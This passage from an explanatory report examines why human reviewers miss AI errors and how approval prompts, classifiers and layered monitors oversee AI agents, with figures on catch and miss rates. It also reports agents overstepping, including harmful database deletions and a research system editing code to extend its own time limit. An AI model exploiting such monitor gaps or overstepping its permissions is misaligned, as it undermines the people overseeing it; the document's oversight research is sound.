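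Misplaced blame can also make the next error more likely. If a hospital disciplines a resident for accepting a default of "three times daily", it may see no need to change the default, and the next resident will use the same order form. Before blaming a reviewer for a missed error, an organisation could mix the same case into the work of several careful colleagues who have the same screen and the same amount of time. If most of them also miss the error, disciplining the first reviewer will do little to prevent the next miss.

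## When reviewers look and still miss the error

Money, time and accountability can all make a reviewer look harder, but they raise the catch rate only if a harder look would reveal the error. In the clerk's inequality, d is the chance that a check finds an error that is there. If d is close to zero, as it was for the people guessing which hotel reviews were fake, no reward will help much.

### Doctors who judged first and still followed the AI

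Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors would notice an AI breaking down. The 48 participants, 18 of whom were final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal and could replay each recording as often as they liked. The researchers told them the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. In fact, it correctly classified 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the sound and the picture on the screen also came from different recordings, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

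Half of the doctors saw the AI's answer before hearing the recording. The other half had to listen and give their own answer first, and could change it after seeing the AI's.

The doctors' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, doctors who saw the AI's answer before judging were right 65% of the time, compared with 52% for those who judged first. The researchers had predicted the opposite, but each group had 24 doctors, so the gap in that block alone could be due to chance.

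The doctors who judged first gave their first answers without help. The accuracy of these answers did not fall significantly as the AI got worse, and from the second block onwards they were more accurate than the doctors' final answers. So the recordings had not become too hard for them. In the last block, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so whenever a doctor's first answer was right, the doctor saw the AI disagree. Final accuracy could fall below unaided accuracy only if doctors changed correct answers to wrong ones.

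For a reviewer who judges first, the catch rate is therefore roughly

catch rate = a × s

Here a is the chance that the reviewer's own answer is right when the AI's is wrong, and s is the chance that the reviewer keeps a right answer after seeing the AI disagree. For example, if the doctors had been right 70% of the time on their own, a final score of 52% would mean they abandoned about a quarter of their correct answers.

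A stronger incentive to be right may not raise s, because a doctor who badly wants the correct diagnosis and believes the AI is 96% accurate has a good reason to switch to its answer. The doctors' confidence in their own answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI, so they may have blamed themselves for the disagreements. The AI was wrong about 20 of the 40 recordings, but only 6 of the 48 doctors said afterwards that they had noticed it getting worse. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said it had.

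Few real systems would fail this badly within 40 cases, and a doctor on a ward would have other information about the patient. But a slower decline might be even harder to notice.

### How much expertise helps

More skilled reviewers should have a higher a, and perhaps a higher s if they know how good they are. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

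| Radiologists | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. The first column includes help from correct suggestions, so it overstates what the radiologists could do alone. The table also can't show how many correct judgements they abandoned.

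Expertise can also affect whether people look. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) studied 20 professionals who thought aloud while using an AI agent to complete a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts were more willing to leave parts unfinished so that they could break the problem down and examine the agent's work. They may have found this effort more worthwhile because they knew what to look for.

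Reviewers can also look carefully but combine the evidence badly. In another experiment with radiologists, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that AI predictions did not improve average performance, but extra information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading.

Radiologists who treat their own judgement and the AI's as independent, when both rest on the same evidence, count that evidence twice. Suppose a radiologist starts at even odds of disease and moves to 4 to 1 after seeing a shadow. The AI also gives odds of 4 to 1. If the two judgements rested on separate evidence, the combined odds would be 16 to 1, or a 94% chance of disease. If both rest on the same shadow, the odds are still about 4 to 1, or 80%. A bigger bonus won't fix this mistake, because the radiologist needs a better way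 to combine the two opinions.

### Making people answer first

Requiring doctors to judge before they see the AI's answer is a form of cognitive forcing, which is any feature that makes people think about a problem before they can accept a proposed answer. The idea came from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" have the same purpose.

The best-known test with AI is by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*. Online participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested answers and explained them, but misidentified the main source of carbohydrate in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion at once. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it. The researchers analysed these three requirements together and found no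 significant differences between them.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with explanation and forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of people who got the answer right despite a wrong suggestion from the AI. But people without any AI did much better on the same meals, so forcing undid only part of the harm from wrong suggestions. It also barely changed overall accuracy. The averages imply that when the AI was right, forcing lowered people's accuracy from about 72% to 67%, which cancelled most of the gain from resisting wrong suggestions.

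Later results are mixed. In the alien-medicine experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people who answered before seeing the advice accepted less poor advice, especially under time pressure. Forcing did not help the heart-sound doctors. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on psychiatric assessments of a patient's risk of violence, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. The same paper cites evidence that showing people part of the AI's solution and having them work out the rest reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with giving no explanation, but that showing the complete solution worked better.

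These results would make sense if forcing mainly makes people form their own view. Forming a view helps when it is likely to be right and the person trusts it, as when someone can see a pile of rice in a photograph. A doctor unsure about a faint murmur, or a psychiatrist guessing whether a patient will become violent, may form a view but drop it as soon as the AI disagrees. None of these studies tested this explanation directly.

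The questions reviewers must answer in the interface also matter. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) studied AI systems that write a plan before carrying out a task. Its 214 participants had to judge whether AI-written drafts were ready to use. Before reviewing a draft, some had to identify unstated assumptions in the AI's plan, some had to work out what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

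The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without making the work feel more demanding. Asking both kinds of question seemed to add nothing and may have made matters worse. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so choosing between the two by surveying reviewers would have led to the less effective kind.

### Practising with failures

Training can expose people to an automated system's mistakes. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested the effect of such training in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008). Their 24 participants ran a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. Some had experienced rare failures of the aid during training. For each diagnosis, the researchers recorded how much of the necessary information participants looked up to verify it, which measures checking more directly than time or confidence.

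People who had experienced the aid's failures checked more, although still not always enough. Those who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked little. The effect of experiencing failures is more encouraging than the result of the cockpit experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in which teaching crews about automation bias had no detectable effect. Experiencing a failure may convince people that the aid can be wrong even when being taught so does not.

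That benefit comes from getting people to look, so it should be smaller when they already look but can't recognise the errors. People also learn from a failure only if they know it was one. The heart-sound doctors saw 20 wrong answers in a series of 40. Nobody told them which answers were wrong, and most noticed no change.

### Following an agent's steps

A better display should help reviewers who miss errors because the evidence is hard to find. AI agents often come with a trace, a record of the agent's steps, its reasons for them and what was on the screen. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examined how well people use these traces to find errors, in three studies with 12 people each. The participants worked for a large technology firm and used Magentic-UI, an AI agent that operates a web browser.

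In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common fault, which occurred six times, was that the agent could not find the children's price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of the three got the right answer. The aquarium's prices also varied from day to day, and the three participants who noticed this wanted to handle it in different ways, such as using the average or the highest price.

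The second study compared three summaries of the trace. People identified 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with text that linked to the evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so the ranking is uncertain. But the participants' explanations show how a trace can mislead. Six of the 12 accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical", but an agent can visit the right websites in the right order and still copy down the wrong number.

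For the third study, the researchers built a display around the checklist. The display marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, listed the agent's assumptions, and linked both to the relevant screenshots. Each participant judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
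| Seconds taken when people identified a wrong answer | 271 | 230 |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The published figures imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy rose slightly with the new display because people rejected no correct answers, whereas they had rejected two with the ordinary trace. They were also more confident in the errors they missed, though with so few cases the size of that change is very uncertain.

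The green ticks may explain some of the extra confidence. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so a step that the trace wrongly recorded as complete still got a tick. Reading the ticks is therefore not checking in the strict sense, because they add no evidence beyond the agent's output. The Septra barcode scanner had the same flaw, since it compared the dose with the order that contained the error.

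People also tended to check what was easy to check. They redid the agent's arithmetic and compared its text with the screenshots, which would have looked diligent, but they missed errors elsewhere. They could browse the web freely and had about five minutes for each answer, and many did the task again themselves. That may have hidden a difference between the displays, since people who redo the work hardly need a trace. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday life.

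### Decisions with no right answer

Some of the choices an agent makes cannot be errors, because experts could reasonably choose either way. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), which summarises the paper *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, describes the usual assumption that an expert who delegates the coding still makes the decisions that matter. In the paper, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption with 50 analysts who specialised in estimating cause and effect from data.

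The analysts spent about an hour using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand or end it. They had to make four decisions about method. According to Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, these included whether to measure crop yield per hectare or relative to operating costs, and whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to bigger producers.

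For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, but the analysts did not know this. The agent had instructions to argue honestly, never falsify data, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Analysts chose the option it favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. On average, they were therefore 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the other option.

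The agent usually gave its view before the analysts gave theirs, and in 39% of decisions they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). But the agent also influenced analysts who had already taken a side. When it disagreed with them, they switched 60% of the time. The switching rate in the heart-sound trial was only about 40%, though unlike in that trial, switching here was not a mistake.

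The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller direct effect (17 percentage points, p = 0.069), which could have been chance. However, the four earlier coin flips together predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The researchers had not planned that analysis, but it suggests that someone can control a conclusion by choosing the method.

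Afterwards, 52% of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They remembered most of their decisions accurately. When asked to justify them, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. So a written justification is poor evidence of independent judgement. The analysts may still have been aware of the agent's influence, because people asked to justify a choice usually give reasons rather than say where they heard them.

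Because both options were defensible, the study measured deference and had no catch rate. The 86% is therefore not an estimate of how often analysts would accept a wrong answer. Deferring may even have been sensible, since L is close to zero when two methods seem equally good, and an analyst gains little by arguing. The analysts were also new to farming, and the researchers had told the agent to take a side. But KIberblick reports that an agent without such instructions also had preferences, choosing the same five options in 91% of runs. A cooperative that hired ten analysts for independent opinions might get the same opinion from all of them, and a reviewer looking for mistakes would find none.

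### Telling motivation from ability

An organisation can find out why its reviewers miss errors by planting known errors in ordinary work and randomly assigning the reviewers to one of four groups: normal conditions, a substantial bonus for accuracy, much more time per case, or both the bonus and the extra time.

| Result | Likely limit |
|---|---|
| The bonus alone raises the catch rate | Motivation |
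| Extra time alone raises it | Time |
| Only the two together raise it | Both |
| Nothing raises it, although reviewers check more | Ability or information |
| Nothing raises it, and reviewers behave as before | Unclear: the bonus may be too small, or the habit too strong |

The catch rate alone can't distinguish the last two rows, so the organisation has to record whether reviewers opened more of the evidence, as Bahner and colleagues did. The test also has to run long enough for old habits to fade.

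The organisation should also count correct cases that reviewers wrongly reject. Suppose the bonus raises the share of errors they reject from 40% to 55%, but also raises the share of correct cases they reject from 5% to 10%. Then d′, the measure used for rare targets, is 1.4 with and without the bonus, which means reviewers have become more willing to reject cases but no better at telling errors from correct cases.

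It takes a lot of data to show that the share of errors reviewers catch hasn't changed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50%, a study needs about 385 planted errors per group, and more if a few reviewers handle them all. The final study of agent traces had 24 wrong answers per display, so it could easily have missed a useful improvement.

If neither reward nor more time helps, the organisation still has to find out whether reviewers lack ability or information. It can give the same cases to its best reviewers on the same screen, and to ordinary reviewers with extra evidence, such as the original invoice. If the best reviewers catch the errors, training or different staff may help. If only the reviewers with the invoice catch them, the screen lacks information that reviewers need. If neither group does, people cannot reliably catch these errors by reviewing the output,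 and the organisation needs another way to prevent them.

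## People approving the actions of AI agents

An AI coding agent edits files, runs commands and fetches web pages on a programmer's computer. Many agents stop before certain actions and wait for permission, so the programmer acts as a reviewer, sometimes hundreds of times in one working session.

### What a permission prompt shows

In an example from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, the agent is about to run a project's tests. The prompt shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command (`npm test`) and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The user can approve the command, approve it and not be asked again about commands of this kind, approve it and let an automated check approve later actions, or refuse. Most commands that only read files run without a prompt.

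When an agent asks for approval, it cannot continue until the user answers, so the user can't overlook the prompt but can answer without reading it. Reading the prompt isn't always enough to check the action either, because the agent writes the description and the command doesn't always show what will happen. If a command runs a script, for instance, the prompt may show the script's name but not its contents, and the user has to open the file to find out what it does.

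*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user let the agent act without asking. In 31, some of which overlap with those 80, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A larger or brighter prompt would not have helped in either situation.

### How often people say yes

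According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Anthropic thinks such a high rate suggests many users click by reflex. But a high approval rate, like a high override rate, proves little unless we know how many of the requests were bad.

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, so they don't approve everything they're shown. They may read plans more carefully than commands, because a bad plan can waste an afternoon and most commands do no damage. But plans may also be wrong more often, since they involve choices the user has opinions about, and rejecting a plan is an easy way to ask for changes. If 39% of plans and 3% of commands were unsatisfactory, users who read both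 with equal care would reject them at those rates.

Users' own accounts suggest that they read some permission requests more carefully than others. *Let the Agent Do It?* surveyed 107 software practitioners. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. One interviewee with three hours left to deliver some work said they were not going to read anything.

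### One dangerous command among harmless ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The researchers changed only the text, so nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Anthropic also tested its classifier, an AI model that decides whether to block an agent's actions, on the same commands. The published totals give this breakdown:

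| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers' catch rate was 13.6%, compared with 89% for the classifier. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier wrongly allowed, so blocking every command that either refused would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

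Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This looks like the habituation that researchers have found with browser warnings. But if testers had kept up their early rate throughout, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143, so the decline accounts for only about 36 of the 910 misses, or 4%.

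Habit may explain more of the misses than that, because testers who already used coding agents may have approved thousands of actions before the test. But habit may not explain the whole decline. Someone who has seen fifty harmless prompts has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too. Testers who click quickly may also get through more prompts, and careless testers would then make up a larger share of those answering the late ones.

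The testers also had little to lose from a destructive command, because they were working in a test environment rather than their own code. In the clerk's inequality, L was close to zero, and p must have seemed close to zero too. They knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful, but they did not know that the evaluation concerned their approvals and may have assumed that only the coding mattered.

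The low catch rate may be due to low stakes, or to testers not reading or not understanding the commands. The study cannot separate these explanations, because it did not vary the testers' pay, time or accountability. Asking testers about a command straight after they approved it would show whether they had taken it in. Asking similar testers to pick out the dangerous commands from a list would show whether they could recognise the danger when looking for it.

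Other reviewers did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, where people who approved actions one at a time caught about 60% of the overreaching ones. Their only task was to supervise the agent, and 7 of the 18 actions they reviewed were overreaching. Anthropic's testers also had coding to do, and they saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones. Both differences should lower the testers' catch rate, as they did in the research on competing tasks and rare targets, but the two studies also used different people and different actions.

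A classifier that blocks dangerous actions is useful only if it lets most harmless ones go ahead. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. Some of those 52 came from sessions in which the employee had refused the action, so people sometimes catch an agent overreaching in their own work. Anthropic warned at the time that the classifier was no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems. The August study compared a newer version with ordinary testers who had little at stake, so it does not show that the classifier beats a careful reviewer.

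Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it used the study to support making the classifier the default for many users. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that constant approval requests do not keep people safe, but noted that the classifier would still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Willison also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that the system resists malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

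### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use, where people had their own work at stake. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to share their data. An AI model rated how much harm the agent had done in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

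Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm that was at least that severe and that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions that used the classifier. Anthropic found that the rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they depend on what the safety system flags. Suppose people run 10,000 sessions of each kind, and the system flags 100 of the manual ones and 300 of the classifier ones. About 6 manual sessions and 7 classifier sessions would contain serious harm, and the classifier's advantage would disappear. The system could flag more classifier sessions if, for example, it reacted to attempts that the classifier had blocked.

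Users also chose which mode to work in. Those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is, or they may have been more cautious, which would make it look better. People who share their data may differ from those who don't, and the AI model's ratings may not have accurately reflected what users wanted. The result is consistent with the tester study, but a fair comparison would assign the mode at random and count harm across all sessions.

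### Rules that stop the prompts

Many users avoid the prompts by writing allow-rules, which let Claude Code run certain commands without asking. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of its command-line version had written at least one allow-rule for shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer. Anthropic found that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules almost as broad. The share of users with allow-rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

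62% of users had turned off permission prompts at some point or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off.

Approving commands with a broad rule makes sense for someone who expects almost every prompt to be harmless. Reading 200 prompts at 15 seconds each takes 50 minutes, while writing the rule takes one decision. A practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* said that having to click every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster. But the rule also removes the chance to refuse the rare dangerous command, and it can stay in force after it stops making sense. When a user chooses "don't ask again" for a shell command, Claude Code saves the rule for later sessions on the same project.

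These habits make the 97% approval rate harder to interpret, because it covers only the prompts that people still see. If users mostly write rules that allow routine commands, the remaining prompts should deserve more attention than average, which makes a 3% refusal rate more worrying. But if users have also allowed the riskiest commands, the remaining prompts may be mostly trivial.

Asking people to write better rules in advance may not help much. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, one group wrote rules before the agent started work. Most of these rules told the agent to ask each time, which postponed the decision. The group then approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% for people who had no rules and decided on each action individually. The two groups saw different selections of prompts, so the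 rules may not have caused this difference. But in the first 94 participants analysed, the group with rules also blocked 25 percentage points less overreach in total.

### Care with code and care with actions

Some programmers may approve an agent's actions freely because they plan to review the code it writes later. That review can miss harmful actions, since a command can delete data or expose a password without changing the code.

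Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance. These are self-reports, and approving an action quickly may be reasonable if the agent works in an isolated environment.

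Among developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowing about the problems probably does not make people careless. Instead, people who approve actions freely may see more go wrong. But the result gives little support to the idea that reviewers only need to be reminded of the danger.

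For most types of action, developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving without close review more often than other developers did. The clerk's inequality predicts the opposite if those developers personally bear more of the loss from a mistake. They may not bear more of it, or they may rely on later tests to catch problems. Developers who inspected diffs, which show what has changed in the code, were less likely to approve four risky types of action without close review. Diffs may help by giving people something concrete to check, or careful people may use them more.

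### Whether people review AI-written code more carefully

Reviewers say they are stricter with code from an AI. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners about reviewing pull requests, which are proposed changes that others can inspect before they are added to a project. About 61% said they required more evidence for AI-written changes. If they still had doubts, 44% said they would block an AI-written change, and 19% said they would block a human-written one.

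Experiments show less evidence of this extra strictness. Rahman and colleagues describe a study by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept revisions labelled as written by a human or an AI. The label had no clear effect, but developers accepted more wrong revisions when the code was more complex. They seem to have assumed that code they found too hard to follow was correct, whereas a cautious reviewer would have rejected it.

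*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) reports an eye-tracking experiment in which programmers reviewed human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-written. They looked at the labelled parts for longer but did not review them more thoroughly overall. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026), reviewers saw code with randomly assigned labels for the author's rank and use of AI. The rank labels biased their ratings, but the AI labels did not.

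Developers who read AI-written code more carefully do seem to make fewer mistakes. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 developers, only 25% of whom said they read every line before running it. Developers who read more carefully reported accepting buggy code less often (a correlation of −0.53, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). However, developers who never look closely may not know how many bugs they accepted, and those who consider themselves careful may be reluctant to admit mistakes.

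Public records of code review are harder to interpret. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) studied 33,596 pull requests that agents submitted to popular projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, and 84% showed no human involvement in a review. But in projects that received pull requests from both agents and humans, people visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' and 30.8% of the humans', which makes the low overall figures weaker evidence of wholesale rubber-stamping.

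About 26% of human comments on the agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, compared with 2% on human-written pull requests. Duma and colleagues also point out that people can inspect code without commenting, so the lack of a comment does not prove that nobody looked.

Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, examined 278,790 review conversations and found that people exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on human-written code. Reviewers may have been more careful with the AI-written code, or it may have needed more correction. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that many studies draw on the same collection of GitHub records, yet disagree about whether AI-written code gets more or less review effort, depending on which agents and projects they include. None of these records shows what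 share of errors the reviewers caught.

### Whether supervising agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents weakens the abilities people need to do it. Users have to pursue their own goals while judging the agent's plans, commands and results, which arrive faster than they can follow. They come to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. As they do less of the work themselves, they also lose the knowledge needed to recognise mistakes. This extends Bainbridge's argument about plant operators to people who use AI agents.

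Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, tired users who approve whatever looks fluent will teach agents to produce confident summaries and oversimplified plans. These are easier to approve without thinking, so later approvals become even less informative.

A person's approval may be only weak evidence that a command is safe. Anthropic reports that its testers approved 86.4% of dangerous commands and that its users approve 97% of all requests. If the same people approved 86.4% of dangerous commands and 97% of safe ones, an approval would raise the odds that a command was safe by only about 12%. Real users might be more careful than the testers, which would make their approvals stronger evidence.

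The evidence for lasting damage is weaker than the evidence that people often supervise badly. Mitchell and colleagues cite people's accounts of losing concentration and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people using AI to write essays. Neither shows that those people became worse at catching an agent's errors. The tester study doesn't show this either, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. They may have lost skills before the study began or never had them. A better test would plant errors in the same people's work over several months and randomly assign some of them to do part of that work without AI.

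Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Some feared losing the skills they needed to judge the AI's work. But many limited the problem by delegating tasks whose results they could easily verify, and more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work. The available models were much weaker in August 2025, when the study was done, so people may since have delegated work that is harder to check.

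Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent asks the person to authorise actions within a longer plan. Agents may also change faster than people can adjust. The spread of allow-rules suggests that people are already adapting, but by reducing the number of prompts they see rather than by reading them better.

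Another objection is that clearer explanations and better records will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these can help, but reply that reading an explanation takes attention that reviewers lack, and that a wrong explanation can increase misplaced trust. The improved display for agents' traces did not raise the catch rate, which partly supports their caution.

Another objection is that better training will make agents safe enough to need little supervision. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that training can do this if it relies on approvals from people who are not checking. Their doubt is a good reason to test whether reviewers approve known errors before training on their approvals, but it does not rule out training on other evidence.

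They propose remedies for reviewers' motivation as well as their attention. They want employers to reward good reviewing, drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, and avoid giving the job to anyone who benefits from an approval. A programmer working alone with an agent cannot meet the last condition, because the programmer decides whether to stop the agent and also wants the task finished.

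## Designing human review of advanced AI

An organisation that runs many AI agents has more options than a programmer working alone. It can have someone with no stake in the task review an action, choose which actions reach that person, and make some actions impossible. All of this has to fit within the time its reviewers have.

Suppose an organisation's agents take 1,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful, and its reviewers have four hours a day in total. If they review every action, they have 14.4 seconds for each. These figures, and those below that build on them, are illustrative.

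### Asking for fewer, larger decisions

The organisation could ask people to approve whole tasks instead of single actions. If the 1,000 actions belong to 20 tasks, the reviewers have 12 minutes to read the plan for each. A plan also shows what the actions are for, which a single command often does not.

But one careless approval now covers about 50 actions, and the agent may not keep to the plan. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe an automated research system that let users limit how long an experiment ran. When experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A reviewer who had approved a sensible plan would have had no chance to object to the edit.

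People could review the finished work instead, but that is too late to stop an irreversible action. Mitchell and colleagues add that checking outputs alone does not reliably catch agents' errors. Reviewing only the finished work therefore suits tasks that the organisation can undo. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article published by Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) quotes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three proposed code changes in the morning. The engineer could easily discard a bad proposal, but could have undone overnight changes to a live database less easily.

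### Sending people only some of the actions

An automatic screen, usually another AI model, can let routine actions through and send the rest to a person. If it sends 5%, the reviewers get 50 actions a day and have 288 seconds for each. If those 50 include 90% of the harmful actions and the reviewers catch 70% of the harmful ones they see, the system stops

0.90 × 0.70 = 63%

of all harmful actions. Of the 10 each day, one never reaches a person, the reviewers miss 2.7, and they stop 6.3.

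Screening also raises the share of harmful actions among those reviewers see to 18%, compared with 1% of all actions. A check is therefore more likely to be worthwhile, and reviewers should be less inclined to assume that there is nothing to find.

Sending more actions to reviewers catches more of the harmful ones but leaves less time to check each. The table uses Lijo's model of checking time and assumes that finding a problem takes four minutes on average.

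| Actions sent to a person | Seconds for each | Harmful actions sent | Reviewers' catch rate | Harmful actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14.4 | 100% | 6% | 6% |
| 10% | 144 | 97% | 45% | 44% |
| 5% | 288 | 90% | 70% | 63% |
| 2% | 720 | 60% | 95% | 57% |

The best share of actions to send to a person depends on how well the automated screen ranks them and how long each check takes. Before Anthropic released its own classifier, an engineer at Nuro had built a prototype that approved 90% of actions automatically and sent the sensitive ones to a person.

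At a large AI company, monitors that flag only a tiny share of the work can still produce more flags than people can read. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag one or two in every thousand records of its internal agents' work, or about 100,000 a week. AI filters and summarises these flags, and people read about 50 of them. Reading them all at 288 seconds each would take 8,000 hours a week, the work of about 200 full-time reviewers.

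Designers of a review screen should weigh the possible damage from an error as well as its likelihood. A 1% chance of deleting a customer database may deserve more attention than a 50% chance of misnaming a file. Sending people the cases an AI is unsure about also depends on how well its uncertainty predicts its mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points when working alone. To make both 76% reliable, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's, presumably because the second system's uncertainty better predicted its errors.

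The most serious weakness is that nobody sees a harmful action that the screen lets through. Reading a random sample of the passed actions helps only a little. In the example, the screen passes 950 actions a day, one of them harmful, so reviewers who read 10 of the 950 each day would come across a harmful one about once every 95 days.

### When one AI checks another

A second screen might catch what the first one lets through. If each misses a share m of harmful actions, the share that both miss is

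m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

The correlation between the two screens' misses, ρ, is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both screens always miss the same actions. If each screen misses 10% of harmful actions, together they miss 1% when ρ is 0 but 5.5% when ρ is 0.5. A weaker second screen can therefore be the better addition. If it misses 20% of harmful actions but its misses are unrelated to the first screen's, the two together miss 2%.

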